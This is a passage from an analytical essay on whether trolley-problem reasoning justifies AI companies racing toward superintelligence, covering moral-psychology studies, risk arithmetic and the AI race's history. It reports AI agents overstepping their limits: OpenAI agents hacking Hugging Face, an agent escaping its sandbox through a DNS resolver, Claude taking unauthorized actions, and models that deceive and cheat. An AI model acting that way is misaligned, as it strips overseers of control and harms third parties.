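The order of the two cases mainly affected ratings of the Switch case, the more acceptable of the two. People who saw it first rated it 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral, while people who saw it second rated it 4.2, on the bad side. Ratings of the push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or said they had held a stable view of it beforehand, were no less affected by the order. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the Switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second.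 This effect looks larger than the one for other philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists, so the difference could be due to chance. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later work has confirmed that moral philosophers are subject to order effects.

One of the 2012 findings did not replicate. In that study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, compared with 46% after seeing them in the other. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, with no reliable difference. It also isn't obvious that changing one's rating is a mistake. Someone who has just thought about shoving a hiker to his death may see more clearly what happens to the workman on the side track, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman do not rule out a rational explanation.

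The studies didn't cover AI companies, so applying their results to that debate is an extrapolation. Still, a defender who opens with the switch case and a critic who opens with the concentration camp guard should probably expect different answers from the same audience, even one made up of ethicists.

The wording of a choice mattered even more than the order. In the same experiment, participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saved nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many would die. In the first such scenario they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many would be saved, and 79% when they were described by how many would die.

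The argument for continuing can be redescribed just as easily. On the invented figures used earlier, a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 35%. It is also developing AI in a world where that risk is 35%. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is built into the trolley story, because the story begins with five people who will die unless somebody acts.

### When the choice is real

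All of those answers were about imaginary people. Experimenters cannot stage the classic cases for real, as the review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025) points out, so psychologists have used smaller harms instead.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought students at Ghent University one at a time into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students didn't know that. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% let the timer run out. Among 83 others who only read a description of the set-up, 34% said they would let it run out.

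The students in the room had also answered ten ordinary trolley-style dilemmas a week or two earlier. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. Students with more empathy for animals also felt worse about choosing, but did not choose differently. An AI executive's evident distress may therefore be sincere but a poor guide to what the executive will decide.

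Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, replied that they had found the opposite in 2014. Their participants could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, lost a meal in a Ugandan orphanage.

| Participants and harm | Said they would redirect it | Redirected it when the choice seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Ghent, shocks to mice | 66% | 84% |
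| British participants, children's meals | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants, children's meals | 73% | 49% |

Colman and colleagues also doubted that the students had believed in the shocks. This is a serious worry, because the students on average rated their certainty that no shock would come at 55%. But only 12 were completely sure, and leaving out the most sceptical did not change the results. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets answered that the meals were a different sort of harm, since the experiment gave the children extra food whatever anyone clicked. They conceded that their study was too small to show that ordinary dilemmas predict imagined choices better than real ones.

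Newer experiments have found a link between hypothetical and real choices, though not a strong one. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and colleagues gave 794 people a version of the dilemma with human volunteers and real shocks. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted the real choices moderately well, though Bostyn later called the connection "only very modest". When participants faced the same choice again after watching the first shocks, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), Dickinson had 301 people decide which strangers on an imaginary track would lose a one-dollar bonus. Their choices in life-and-death trolley problems four or five years earlier helped predict these decisions, although the stakes were small.

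Approval of the switch in a survey is therefore only a rough guide to what people would do, and the experiments with mice and meals differ on the direction of the error. The second round of shocks matters more for AI. When people have to choose again, they want to know who has already been harmed, and a question about a single trolley leaves that out.

### Pay, status and sincere belief

The people pressing these buttons had nothing to gain from either choice. People at AI companies have salaries, shares that could become extremely valuable, and a place in what many of them consider the most important project of their lifetimes. These give them a reason to find the argument for continuing convincing. The danger is what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which a person can, in complete good faith, require less proof for a conclusion they would like to be true than for one that would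 require sacrifices.

People also overestimate what they would give up. Colman and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which participants said they would sacrifice more money to spare others from mild electric shocks than they did when the shocks were real. An employee who expects to resign if the work becomes too dangerous could be making the same error, and so could a chief executive who says the company would stop.

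But money may not be the main influence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that conversations with people connected to the companies have persuaded him that belief in futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. He could easily have blamed greed, since he thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence and regards the companies' conduct as negligent. He allows that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may have added pressure. His sources are anonymous and he is guessing at motives, but the explanation is plausible.

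Newport argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. His example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability. He thinks OpenAI ran the test recklessly because it saw a good score as a step toward superintelligence. If he is right, trolley thinking can lead people to do harm even when they aren't motivated by greed, because almost any harm looks small compared with the fate of everyone on Earth.

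None of this makes the argument false. Whether a rival would build superintelligence anyway doesn't depend on who owns shares in Anthropic. Self-interest matters when outsiders have to take an insider's word, which they must do more for some premises than others. Anyone can see how many companies are building frontier models and how fast the models improve, which is most of the evidence for premise 1. But a company's own staff use information that others lack to judge whether it is really the careful one and whether it removes more risk than it adds. An outside check is most useful for these claims.

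Critics have interests too. A researcher who has resigned would like to believe that resigning was right, and a commentator can win readers with alarm or scorn. Testimony deserves extra weight when the speaker sacrifices something to give it. This counts in favour of people who gave up well-paid jobs, and of executives who ask for limits on their own companies, unless those limits would mainly protect their companies' lead.

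Insiders can test their own reasoning by imagining a competitor making the same argument. Altman made it about Google in 2015, and the staff of any frontier company could make it about another company today. If people at two companies each justify their work by pointing to the other's carelessness, at least one group is wrong about which company is more careful.

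## Control: what one company's choice can change

Being more careful than its rivals gives a company a reason to keep building only if its choice changes the outcome. In the trolley problem, the bystander's choice certainly changes the outcome, because the switch works and its results are known. A company that stays at the frontier may never come first, may build a dangerous system if it does come first, and may make its rivals hurry in the meantime.

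### Risk instead of certain death

The legal scholar Barbara Fried thinks differences like these make trolley cases a poor guide to most real decisions. In *What Does Matter?* (2012), she noted that the agent in a trolley case normally knows for certain what each option will lead to. The agent is also an individual rather than an institution, the victims are particular people close by, and the choice comes up once. Most of the harm people do to strangers comes instead from useful activities with a small chance of killing somebody, such as those of a motorist, a builder or a drug company. Nobody knows beforehand whether anyone will die or who it will be.

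Fried was mainly attacking the moral theories that philosophers support with trolley cases. A rule against killing one person to save five doesn't help a town set a speed limit. If the rule forbids any chance of killing, nobody may drive, and if it forbids only unreasonable risks, somebody has to decide which risks are unreasonable. Fried argued that philosophers who reject weighing total losses against total gains generally end up doing it once they turn to risk. She also thought trolley cases make hard trade-offs between people look like freak events, when almost any large-scale activity involves them.

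A defender of the cases can answer that Foot and Thomson built them to isolate one feature at a time, and that risk can be added later. A better reply is that moral rules can handle risk without adding up everyone's gains and losses. Some philosophers ask whether each person, looking ahead, would be better off if everyone accepted the risk. A speed limit can pass this test, because nearly everybody benefits from the roads. A company's work could pass it too, if it lowers each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe. But that condition restates premise 4. Fried's point therefore holds against the trolley comparison, even if it fails against moral rules in general, because a defender of the company needs estimates of risk and can't get them from the verdict on the switch.

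### Absolute rules and small probabilities

Absolute rules, such as never building anything that could cause human extinction, are hard to apply when outcomes are only probable, so a critic can't easily use one to avoid the estimates. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, explains why with an example. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can prevent it only by shooting the skier. You don't know whether the skier means to kill the ten or has no idea they are there. In the first case, you may shoot in their defence, but in the second, shooting would break the rule against intentionally killing an innocent person.

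If the rule forbids any shot with the slightest chance of killing an innocent person, it forbids nearly all defence of others. The natural fix is to allow a shot when the chance of innocence is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different group of ten people. Each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Judged separately, each shot is allowed, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 7.8%, so you may not shoot both.

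A company that limits the risk of each model separately could still build up a larger total risk. If its rule allows any training run with less than a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, it can carry out ten runs at 1% each without breaking the rule. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then about 9.6%.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that moral constraints protect people individually. On this view, each skier has a claim against being shot, and the risk to one doesn't strengthen the other's complaint, so the two risks need not be added together. This reply works well for the skiers but is much less useful to an AI company, because every training run endangers the same people, and each of them can complain about the whole 9.6% risk.

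Another reply is to apply the threshold to plans instead of single acts. Someone who sets out to shoot both skiers is choosing a combined risk of 7.8% and should judge the plan by that figure. It can be unclear where a plan begins and ends, particularly if a company decides on its next model only after finishing the last, but a company with a schedule of models clearly has a plan. A third option is to give the rule great weight without treating it as absolute. Foot may have had this in mind when she declined to say that injuring one person for the sake of others is forbidden whatever the stakes. On either approach, a critic who believes in moral constraints still has to estimate the risk.

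### When staying lowers the risk

A short calculation combines premises 2, 3 and 4. Let *s* be the chance of catastrophe if a rival is first and *r* the chance if the careful company is first. Let *q* be the chance that staying in the race puts the careful company first. The extra speed from staying adds *a* to the total risk, and the company also loses the chance to reduce that risk by *b* by setting an example of stopping.

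If the company stops, the total risk is *s* − *b*. If it stays, the total risk is *qr* + (1 − *q*)*s* + *a*, which is the same as *s* − *q*(*s* − *r*) + *a*. Staying is therefore safer only if:

*q*(*s* − *r*) > *a* + *b*

Suppose *s* is 30%, *r* is 15%, and the company is certain to be first if it stays. The left side is then 15 percentage points, so staying is safer unless the extra speed and the lost example together add more risk than that. If the company has only a 20% chance of being first, the left side falls to three points.

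The 30% and 15% come from an online forum exchange about Anthropic, in which one participant offered them as illustrations of what somebody at the company might believe, not as estimates. Another participant objected that Anthropic would also have to build its system first, and that its success would have to stop rivals from building their own afterwards. The first participant agreed that the net effect is not simply the difference between the two numbers.

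Suppose the careful company comes first with a system that has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival then builds one with an independent 30% chance. The total risk is about 40%, higher than the 30% if only the rival had built a system. So *r* has to include whatever rivals do next, and the careful company gains from being first only if its system changes what they do. The participant who supplied the figures reported that some people think it could, by influencing what people first use AGI for and what expectations and regulations they build around it.

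Amodei relies more on influencing rivals than on beating them. The simplest way to include that influence is to subtract it from *a*, which then stands for the net risk the company adds by taking part. If rivals copy enough of its safeguards, *a* is negative, and staying can be safer even if the company never comes first.

### Evidence for the numbers

**The risks, *s* and *r*.** Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was greater than 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compares this with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. These figures describe the overall danger,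 but the calculation depends on the difference in risk between a careful developer and a careless one. Nobody has measured that difference, and estimating it by subtracting one guess from another increases the uncertainty.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted to dozens of incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Anthropic disclosed three in July, all involving models being tested without their normal cyber safeguards. Amodei describes the incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic, as similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. This is some evidence that *r* is lower than *s*. However, the number of known incidents also depends on how hard each company looked and how much it published, and neither company managed to keep its agents under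 control.

In September Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock market listing on the way. That makes it implausible that *q*, Anthropic's chance of building superintelligence first, is tiny. But a commercial lead in one autumn is weak evidence about who will get there first. The same month, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. A single training run like that could change who is ahead.

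Amodei concedes that a company at the front accelerates the whole field, so the **harm from extra speed, *a***, isn't zero before subtracting the benefit of the company's good influence. There is a separate dispute over how much the companies sped up the race.

**The value of stopping, *b*,** is the hardest to estimate because no frontier company has stopped. In the forum exchange, a machine learning expert who had given up work on AI capabilities about ten years earlier could not say whether it had made any difference. The expert had thought of several good ideas years before others did, but might have carried them out badly. A whole company closing would get far more attention than one person changing careers. It might lead other companies to stop, or its rivals might hire its staff and carry on.

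### What a company can do alone

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of If Anyone Builds It that even if the danger is as low as Amodei believes, people should be scrambling to find an alternative to "never proceed" and "charge ahead". They think a company that feels forced to charge ahead should be begging world leaders to end the race. Without anyone else's agreement, a company can also slow down, withhold models, publish evidence of danger, campaign for rules or pause a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic did some of each in 2026.

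After discovering the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, OpenAI first paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that when the company announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold but smaller ones were continuing. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI was overhauling its research and training systems. Ten days after the announcement, it began training the model more powerful than Astra.

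Anthropic disclosed its own pause around the start of September. For several weeks after its July incidents, it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models, and it had also suspended outside tests of those models' hacking abilities. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that most of the training had resumed by then and that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They add that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

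On 20 September, after OpenAI's first pause, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. It had found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and sent the questions through that. OpenAI published a technical report on the escape and again paused the training of its most advanced models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Kahn concludes that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

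The next delay moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's upcoming frontier model from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing the frontier to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Prokerala, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*).

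| What a company can do alone | Example from 2026 | Likely effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Lowers *a*, and perhaps *q* |
| Withhold a model | Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models | Lowers *a* if rivals feel less pressure |
| Publish evidence of danger | OpenAI described how its agent escaped | Lowers *s* if rivals fix the same flaw |
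| Campaign for rules | Amodei proposed laws on testing and the pace of development | Lowers *s* and *r* if governments act |
| Pause a training run | OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some reinforcement learning | Lowers *r* if the time goes to safety, and perhaps *q* |

It is harder to establish whether one company's restraint changed the other's. Anthropic's first pause became public after OpenAI's, but Anthropic had incidents of its own to respond to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry credited the open letter on pacing instead. The clearest case of imitation is Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* on 12 September, the day Amodei made his call. But making a promise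 is easier than closing a research programme, and these examples come from a company that is still competing. They are better evidence for Amodei's claim that a frontier company can influence its rivals than for the value of stopping altogether.

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its latest delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage has not been ruinous so far. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record less than three months after disclosing its first pause. But both companies kept their pauses short or partial, and nobody has tested how a company would fare after stopping for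 a year.

Even if a company accepts the argument for continuing, it can have good reason to pause without waiting for its rivals. With the earlier figures of 30% for *s*, 15% for *r* and 20% for *q*, staying gains three points before costs. If a delay for safety work cuts *r* to 12%, the difference between the company and its rivals widens to 18 points. The company then gains more than before as long as *q*, its chance of being first, stays above about 17%. If the delay reduces that chance to 10%, the gain falls to 1.8 points. The numbers are invented, but they show why "our rivals won't pause" isn't enough to rule out a pause. The company also has to say how much ground it would lose and how much safer its own system would become.

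A pause is worth that sacrifice only if the company knows how to use the time. Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. OpenAI's second escape showed that two weeks of repairs can miss the next flaw. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that frontier AI development needs a pace that outsiders can predict and verify.

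Mowshowitz suggests a different kind of restraint, in which Anthropic sets its example from second place, or from a tie for first, and adds less to the speed of the race. He relies on Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Amodei answers that a leader can influence the others more strongly. Choosing between these positions requires knowing how quickly influence falls as a company drops back, and the anecdotes about job candidates don't establish that.

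### Whether care makes superintelligence safer

So far the calculation has assumed a meaningful gap between *s* and *r*. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could build superintelligence safely with today's methods, the two may be almost equal. *The Problem* (2024) sets out the same view on behalf of MIRI, the research institute where they work. If the risk is 95% with a rival and 93% with a careful company, even a guaranteed win for the careful company lowers the risk by only two percentage points, and a little extra speed could cancel that reduction.

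Some people at Anthropic agree with part of this view. Hubinger wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers only have methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Critics add that engineers could make aircraft safer by studying crashes, but people might not survive the first serious loss of control over a superintelligence.

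Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that competition rewards care. Their examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after managers had played down a flaw they knew about. Both companies are still very large, which partly supports Anthropic's defenders because it suggests that a careless rival can win. But the examples also suggest that a careful company will feel pressure to cut corners, which would bring *r* closer to *s*.

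Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on what developers do, a belief on which he founded Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees that bad work can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he thinks even Anthropic's best standards are "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. They therefore disagree mainly about whether care will keep helping as AI becomes far more capable.

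Amodei's best evidence on that question is that current models give researchers something realistic to study. He compares earlier work on the dangers of AI agents to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so developers can look for the causes and test remedies. That is an advantage over 2023, but a sceptic can reply that today's models may be as poor a guide to superintelligence as the models of 2023 were to today's.

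A more surprising argument implies that careful work could make *r* higher than *s*. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her is a mistake, because she will still fall, but from higher up. They argue that safety measures likewise make an eventual AI failure worse if a serious failure is bound to happen, if failures get worse as systems become more powerful, and if the measures postpone the first failure until systems are more powerful. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so the attack on Hugging Face doesn't count.

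"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" considers three replies to its argument that safety work could make the first failure worse. Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, developers might limit the damage when a failure comes, or the wider benefits of safety work might outweigh the harm of a worse first failure. The paper casts doubt on the first reply because safety measures depend on fallible people and have to be nearly perfect, while a powerful system can do great damage without being precise.

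The story depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. If the climber has a fair chance of reaching the top, chalk may save her life. The argument therefore gives someone who thinks a catastrophe is avoidable no reason to believe that careful companies are more dangerous. It is a better objection to care that makes today's models well behaved enough to sell and gives a company confidence to build stronger ones, but makes little progress on controlling those stronger models.

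Amodei's case for building depends on the difficulty of alignment falling within a certain range. If aligning superintelligence turns out to be easy, a careless rival will probably manage it too, and *s* and *r* are both low. If it is close to impossible with present methods, both are high. The difference between them is large only if the problem is hard enough that a careless developer would fail but easy enough for a careful one to solve in time. Good news about alignment could therefore weaken the argument that a careful company has to be at the frontier, although it would also make the race less dangerous.

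## Driver or bystander: who created the danger

A company can lower the risk of catastrophe and still have helped to create it. The bystander at Thomson's switch had nothing to do with the runaway trolley, but several people who run frontier AI companies developed the methods that started the present race. Philosophers who write about trolley cases think it matters whether a person helped create the danger, though having done so doesn't always count against them.

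### Why Thomson changed her mind

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson withdrew her earlier view that a bystander may throw the switch. Kamm (2013) sets out Thomson's argument and answers it at length in *Who Turned the Trolley?*. Thomson's bystander can throw the switch either way. If he throws it to the right, the trolley kills one workman. If he throws it to the left, the trolley runs down the spur where he is standing and kills him. If he does nothing, five workmen die.

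Thomson first asked whether the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman instead of himself. She thought not, because someone who wants to do a good deed and can bear the loss himself may not make another person bear it. But she also thought morality doesn't require him to die for five strangers, so he may leave the switch alone.

Thomson then removed the left-hand spur, which brings back the ordinary Switch case. Most people would not turn the trolley on themselves if they could. Thomson thought that such a bystander can't decently feel entitled to impose on the workman a sacrifice he would refuse to make himself. A rare altruist would make it, but the workman has no duty to be an altruist too, and he hasn't agreed to die. Since it would not be wrong for the altruist to do nothing, Thomson concluded that he must not turn the trolley. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with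 reflective equilibrium*, compares the less generous bystander to someone who wants Oxfam to have more money but won't give any of his own, so he steals it from somebody else.

Thomson kept the opposite verdict for the driver. She imagined a motorist whose brakes fail and who can run down five people ahead, steer right and kill one, or steer left and kill himself. Like the trolley driver, he would kill the five even by doing nothing. She thought he ought to steer left. If he won't or can't, he must steer right, because going straight on would do the five an injustice, whereas a bystander who walks away does them none.

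This reverses the usual value of the two roles for an AI company. A defender normally wants the company to be the bystander, who did not create the danger. But if Thomson was right in 2008, not having created the danger is a reason to leave the switch alone, and only the driver may steer toward the one, though he should first accept the loss himself.

The argument only partly applies to AI, because there the same people are on both tracks. Still, the company could often take some of the loss itself, by giving up revenue or part of its lead, before adding to a risk that everyone else has to bear.

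### Two replies

Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that an act can be permissible even for someone who can't decently feel entitled to do it. Suppose you could save five lives by blackening someone's toenail, but you would refuse if the toenail were yours. You can't decently feel entitled to blacken someone else's, but you should do it anyway, because five lives matter more than a toenail. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft when young may enact one if the country needs it. Shaver thinks a person's unwillingness to make the sacrifice himself reveals a flaw in his character but doesn't make the act wrong. Someone too frightened to turn the trolley on himself should take the second-best option and turn it on the one person.

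As for the altruist, Shaver points out that everyone already knew the workman had not consented. Most people still judged five deaths to be worse than one.

Kamm also thinks that imposing harm on someone differs from demanding that they volunteer for it. In her example, you can put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill somebody else. She believes you may do this even if you would not put up the shield if the trolley would bounce toward you instead. She adds that the person in its new path may send the trolley back, so an act can be permissible even though its victim is permitted to resist it.

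Kamm's other objection is to Thomson's principle that someone who will otherwise kill five must kill one instead. In Kamm's example, the driver can press a button that topples a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. She thinks he may not press it, even though he will kill five people if he doesn't. So being the driver can't be enough to justify killing the one, and how he would kill him also matters.

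Rechnitzer concludes that Thomson had good grounds for changing her mind about the bystander but had not justified her position as a whole. One reason is that Thomson never explored giving up the rule that one must let five die rather than kill one.

Shaver seems right that "I wouldn't make this sacrifice" doesn't imply "nobody may be forced to make it". But a weaker version of Thomson's point survives. An executive who wouldn't give up the company's lead to make the world safer has a reason to distrust his judgment that the world should accept more risk for the same purpose.

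### One trolley or several

In every version of the driver's case, the brakes have failed. A frontier company can stop its own training, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 when they stopped some of theirs. If the trolley is one company's programme, that company is the driver and its brakes work, so it should brake rather than steer. The company can say that the brakes have failed only if the trolley is the whole industry, which no single company drives.

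There is a fair case for treating the industry as one trolley. The companies use similar methods, buy similar chips and hire one another's researchers, so the rest can soon build on an advance at any one of them. The first superintelligence might also determine what happens to everyone, whoever builds it. On this reading, the danger was already coming, and a company that makes the leading developer more careful redirects it, which Thomson judged permissible in 1985.

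But each company's system can also go wrong on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which they could not have done if OpenAI had never trained them. Likewise, a model can't escape from Anthropic if Anthropic never builds it. And when a careful company builds a system, its rivals' systems still exist. On this reading, the careful company sends out another trolley, perhaps with better brakes, and hopes that it will somehow stop the first.

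In a similar case from Kamm, the driver can stop the trolley by setting off a bomb, but a piece of the bomb will kill a person nearby. The bomb is a new threat, and Kamm thinks the driver is not permitted to set it off, even though she thinks he may turn the trolley when the same number of people would die.

A defender can answer that Kamm's victim was safe until the bomb went off, while nobody is safe from the rivals' AI. Firefighters sometimes light a fire in the path of a larger one to use up its fuel. They may be right to do so, even though they create a new danger, because it mainly threatens land that would have burned anyway. If each model is a separate threat, this is probably the best defence of building a frontier model. But it requires the new fire to deprive the larger one of fuel, and it isn't obvious that an AI company takes resources away from its rivals. Its successes may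 attract more investment and talent to the whole field.

Much depends on which of the company's activities we consider. When it publishes a safety technique that a rival adopts, it reduces an existing danger without adding one, much like putting up Kamm's shield. Training a more capable model, however, creates something new that could cause harm by itself, which is hard to call only redirecting. Companies say they can't do the safety work well without training such models. If so, the defence of the training depends on how much influence it gives the company, and the company can't simply appeal to the verdict about turning a trolley.

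### Who set the race going

OpenAI began as an answer to Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind. In the month after his email about getting there before Google, Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In another email, which OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk was more agitated, writing to Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. He later wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. In an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he wrote that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

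At its founding, then, OpenAI had a reasonable claim to be a bystander, since the AI race it joined already had one strong competitor. But its leaders soon heard that its plan to reduce the danger could backfire. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court release warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer.

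Amodei joined OpenAI in the middle of that year. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei helped discover the scaling laws, which showed that AI systems improve when developers train them with more data and computing power, even without new algorithms. Four of Anthropic's future founders, including Amodei, helped write the main paper on the subject, which appeared in January 2020. Amodei also led work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT.

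In her book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to increase the scale gradually. He planned to build the model as fast as possible but delay its release, so that OpenAI would have a lead and could use the time to work on safety. In June 2020 OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, and DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models. Hao reports that the heads of Google and Meta were slower to act and committed fully only after ChatGPT came out.

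Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned late that year and founded Anthropic. He told Perrigo that the decision came down to trust and shared values. The Wall Street Journal's account of the split, republished by To Vima, confirms that safety was a concern but also describes years of quarrelling over power and credit. In his last weeks at the company, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that improve the world by selling products with "public good" companies that study AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market.

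Anthropic's best evidence of restraint is that in 2022 it trained its first version of Claude but held it back for safety research, because Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. Two years later he told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it wasn't clear-cut. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive".

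The race started anyway, and the withheld model seems to have played a part. Reuters reported in June 2026 (in an article carried by Inside Retail) that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. Four people familiar with the matter said that Altman then ordered staff to prepare a competing product as quickly as possible. OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant, but it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

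If those sources are right, Anthropic's existence brought the launch forward by about four months, even though the company was trying to avoid that. OpenAI chose to hurry and bears more of the responsibility. But the episode is evidence against the idea that a careful company can develop frontier models without adding to the pressure, as long as it doesn't sell them.

Each company's advances have since spurred the other to respond. According to the same report, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's success with them. A year later, a powerful update to Anthropic's coding tool led OpenAI to put more resources into its own. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. By March 2024, it was selling what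 was, by some measures, the most capable AI system available to the public. Some early supporters say they understood that Anthropic wouldn't release models ahead of its rivals', while some employees have described this as a priority at the time but never a commitment.

Critics within the AI safety movement argue that people who worried about AI did as much as anyone to show the industry how to scale language models, and then founded another competitor, Anthropic. They accept that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but don't think that is good enough.

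Besides pointing to good intentions, the companies' side can argue that faster progress early on makes later progress smoother. Researchers at OpenAI worried about a "hardware overhang", in which developers hold back while chips keep getting better. Somebody could then scale up a very large system suddenly, leaving society little time to adapt. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, has said that in hindsight this smoothing effect seems real. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety research that a slower pace five years earlier would have allowed.

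Critics answer that buying more chips makes manufacturers produce more, which enlarges the supply that was supposed to be the problem. They also note that anyone who wants to move fast could use the same argument. Both points have force, but both sides are guessing at the size of the effect. A defender can also point out that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years.

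Judging by the history alone, OpenAI stopped being a bystander long ago. It trained the models that other companies copied, and its launch of ChatGPT set off the commercial race. Whether someone else would have scaled language models just as quickly is a separate question about causation. Google DeepMind started even earlier, and OpenAI's founders feared its lead.

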